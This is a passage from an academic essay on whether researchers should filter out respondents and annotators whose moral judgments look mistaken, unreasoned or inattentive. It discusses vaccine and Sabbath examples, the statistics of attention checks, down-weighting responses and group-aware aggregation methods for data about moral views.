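Jaggar and Tobin rely mainly on examples and do not measure how often accepted standards silence people. The interviews by Haidt and colleagues offer their argument some support, since a demand for reasons based on harm would have removed mostly poorer participants. Jaggar and Tobin say it is often wise to give more credence to people with better credentials, but that some groups have no fair chance to acquire them. They conclude that intuitions can serve as evidence only after people have selected and refined them by just methods, so they too accept a kind of filter.

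### When a minority view rests on error

A defender of filtering can reply that some minority views are mistaken. Suppose a mother says that vaccinating children is wrong because she believes vaccines cause autism. Her judgment is sincere and she would repeat it next month, but it depends on a false belief. Idealization is supposed to correct judgments like hers. If researchers had to preserve every sincere answer as given, they could remove little besides accidental clicks.

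Jaggar and Tobin would agree that people can be wrong. They are certain that slavery is wrong and that the earth is not flat, because the best reasons available to their own communities support both claims. They add that people who doubt these claims can be persuaded only by evidence and arguments that they themselves can recognise as good.

The reply shows that researchers need not protect every view from correction, but not that they should correct views by deleting people. A researcher could show the mother the evidence on vaccines and ask her again. If she changes her mind, the data will contain her informed judgment. If she doesn't, she may distrust the evidence, or she may object for another reason, such as a belief that the state should leave medical decisions to parents. Deleting her from the data would hide both her response to the evidence and her reasons for objecting.

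Majorities can be wrong in the same way. The public's preference for rescuing non-disabled people may rest partly on bad predictions about life with a disability. If so, an agreement check would keep the judgments based on that error and remove those of people who understood disability better.

### A religious rule with no further reasons

The hardest cases are people who have made no identifiable mistake. An example would be a farmer who says that it is wrong to harvest on the Sabbath, even if a storm is about to destroy the crop. He understands the question, knows what the loss would cost his family, and gives the same answer a month later. When an interviewer asks why, he says that God forbids it, and he has no other reason.

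The farmer would pass an attention check and answer a repeated question the same way. But he would fail an agreement check in most places, and he would fail any filter that required a reason beyond the rule itself.

Enoch's question settles the case if the researcher wants to know what people think, because the farmer holds this view and removing him makes the data less accurate. If she wants evidence about what is right, she would have to show that judgments without further reasons are less reliable than others before removing him. That is difficult, because everyone eventually runs out of reasons. A utilitarian who says that suffering is bad may have no further reason to give either. The farmer may have merely absorbed the rule as a child, but a critic who says so needs evidence, and many people probably acquired their disgust at eating a pet dog in the same way.

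Rawls might have set the farmer's verdict aside because the farmer derived it from a principle. But then he would also have set aside the verdict of a utilitarian who consciously applied her theory.

Jaggar and Tobin's requirements only partly protect the farmer. Demanding that he give reasons without mentioning God would impose a style on him, which they object to. But if he wants the law to forbid everyone from harvesting on the Sabbath, he has to offer people outside his religion reasons they can find plausible, and he has none.

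The farmer's answer should therefore count fully in a description of what people believe. In an argument about what is right, it should get the same weight as any secular judgment that rests on an unexplained rule, and that weight may be small. A legislator may overrule him, but she should say she is doing so on moral or political grounds and not call his answer bad data.

This policy also keeps some ugly answers. If a man sincerely believes, without further reason, that doctors should treat his own ethnic group first, his answer would stay in the description, because removing it would make the population look less prejudiced than it is. Savulescu and colleagues would give his preference no weight in government policy, and a government can follow their advice while keeping his answer in the description.

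### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to use checks unrelated to morality, so that no one has a moral reason to fail them. Allowing one mistake also helps. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used three attention checks and kept everyone who passed at least two, which removed only 12 of 2,171 people. Requiring all three would have removed another 38, 31 of whom had written an explanation or comment, which suggests they were taking part seriously.

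The lenient rule removes fewer attentive people. Suppose attentive people pass each of three checks 95% of the time, people who click at random pass each 20% of the time, and results on different checks are independent. Requiring people to pass all three would remove about 14% of attentive people and nearly all random clickers. The lenient rule, which requires only two, would remove less than 1% of attentive people but let through about 10% of random clickers.

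Even neutral attention checks can misclassify people. The four checks that Nakamura and Imai examined asked about favorite colors, feelings, websites and interest in politics, and they often flagged different people as inattentive. Some attentive people may also fail on purpose. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which compared AI systems with people, used no attention checks, partly because earlier research had found that some respondents see such checks as controlling and defy them. The study still had a filter, because the survey company deleted responses it considered gibberish or nonsense.

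Researchers can also test a check in each group before using it. They might give it in supervised sessions, where they can see that everyone is reading, and reject any question that attentive members of one group fail more often. This is expensive, especially across languages. Small trials are also weak evidence, because even if 30 attentive people from a group all pass, the group's true failure rate could still be about 10%. Such trials also miss dissenters who do not share a demographic trait. Fleisig and colleagues report that in one study of hate speech, raters' social media use and opinions about toxic content helped predict their answers, while gender and education did not.

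Researchers can also ask people who fail a check to explain their answers or to answer again. The interviews by Ryan and colleagues uncovered reasons that automatic tests had missed, but interviews take time and favor articulate people. Repeating a question is quicker. Someone who clicks "yes" or "no" at random will give the same answer twice only half the time. However, this method misses people who always click "no" and flags people who thought again and changed their minds.

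Raters can also show what they based an answer on without defending it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a dataset in which raters had labelled posts and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. On posts where raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive, the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

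This is good evidence that many of the disagreements did not come from misreading. But a careless rater could highlight an obvious insult and then pick any label. The researchers also could not tell cultural differences from personal ones, because they had three raters per post and no demographic data.

Publishing results with and without exclusions takes little extra work, provided that people who fail attention checks can finish the survey. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports both sets of results, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who had passed. It treats this as a sign that inattention added noise without systematic bias, though the same difference would appear if the people who failed were sincere and had weaker preferences.

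Comparing the full sample with the people who passed can also understate a difference, because the people who passed are in both groups. With a pass rate of 61%, a one-point difference in this comparison means a gap of about 2.6 points between those who passed and those who failed. It is therefore better to report results for those who failed as well. The comparison also doesn't show which result is right. In Orange County, the same filter improved estimates of voting by mail but worsened estimates of turnout.

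Reporting pass rates by both group and view would be more informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the filter removed 100 members of the minority, 96 of whom had approved of the practice. Random clicking would have produced about 50 approvals, so it cannot explain this pattern. A habit of agreeing could explain it, and the researcher could test for that by asking some respondents whether they disapprove of the practice rather than whether they approve. But she can only report pass rates for groups she asked about, and detailed tables may identify people in very small groups. Fleisig and colleagues recommend documenting every filter and, where possible, releasing individual answers, but they acknowledge that more detailed data can compromise privacy.

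Researchers can also give doubtful answers less weight instead of deleting them. In the same example, if everyone was sincere, true approval was 32% and the filter reduced the estimate to 25.4%. Counting everyone who failed at half weight gives 29%, which removes about half of the error. But if the people who failed were careless, half weight leaves half of their noise in the data. The choice of weight is somewhat arbitrary, and a very low weight amounts to deletion, as in the Dawid-Skene example, where four of ten raters remained in the data with almost no influence.

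A method that estimates separate answers for different groups can reduce this problem. In simulations with one such method, *NUTMEG* (2025), estimates of minority opinion became less accurate as spam increased, which is a reason to keep some kind of filter. Smaller minorities also needed more raters per item. If a minority makes up 10% of the raters and each item gets three raters at random, about 73% of items will have no minority rater. With 15 raters per item, about 21% still will have none.
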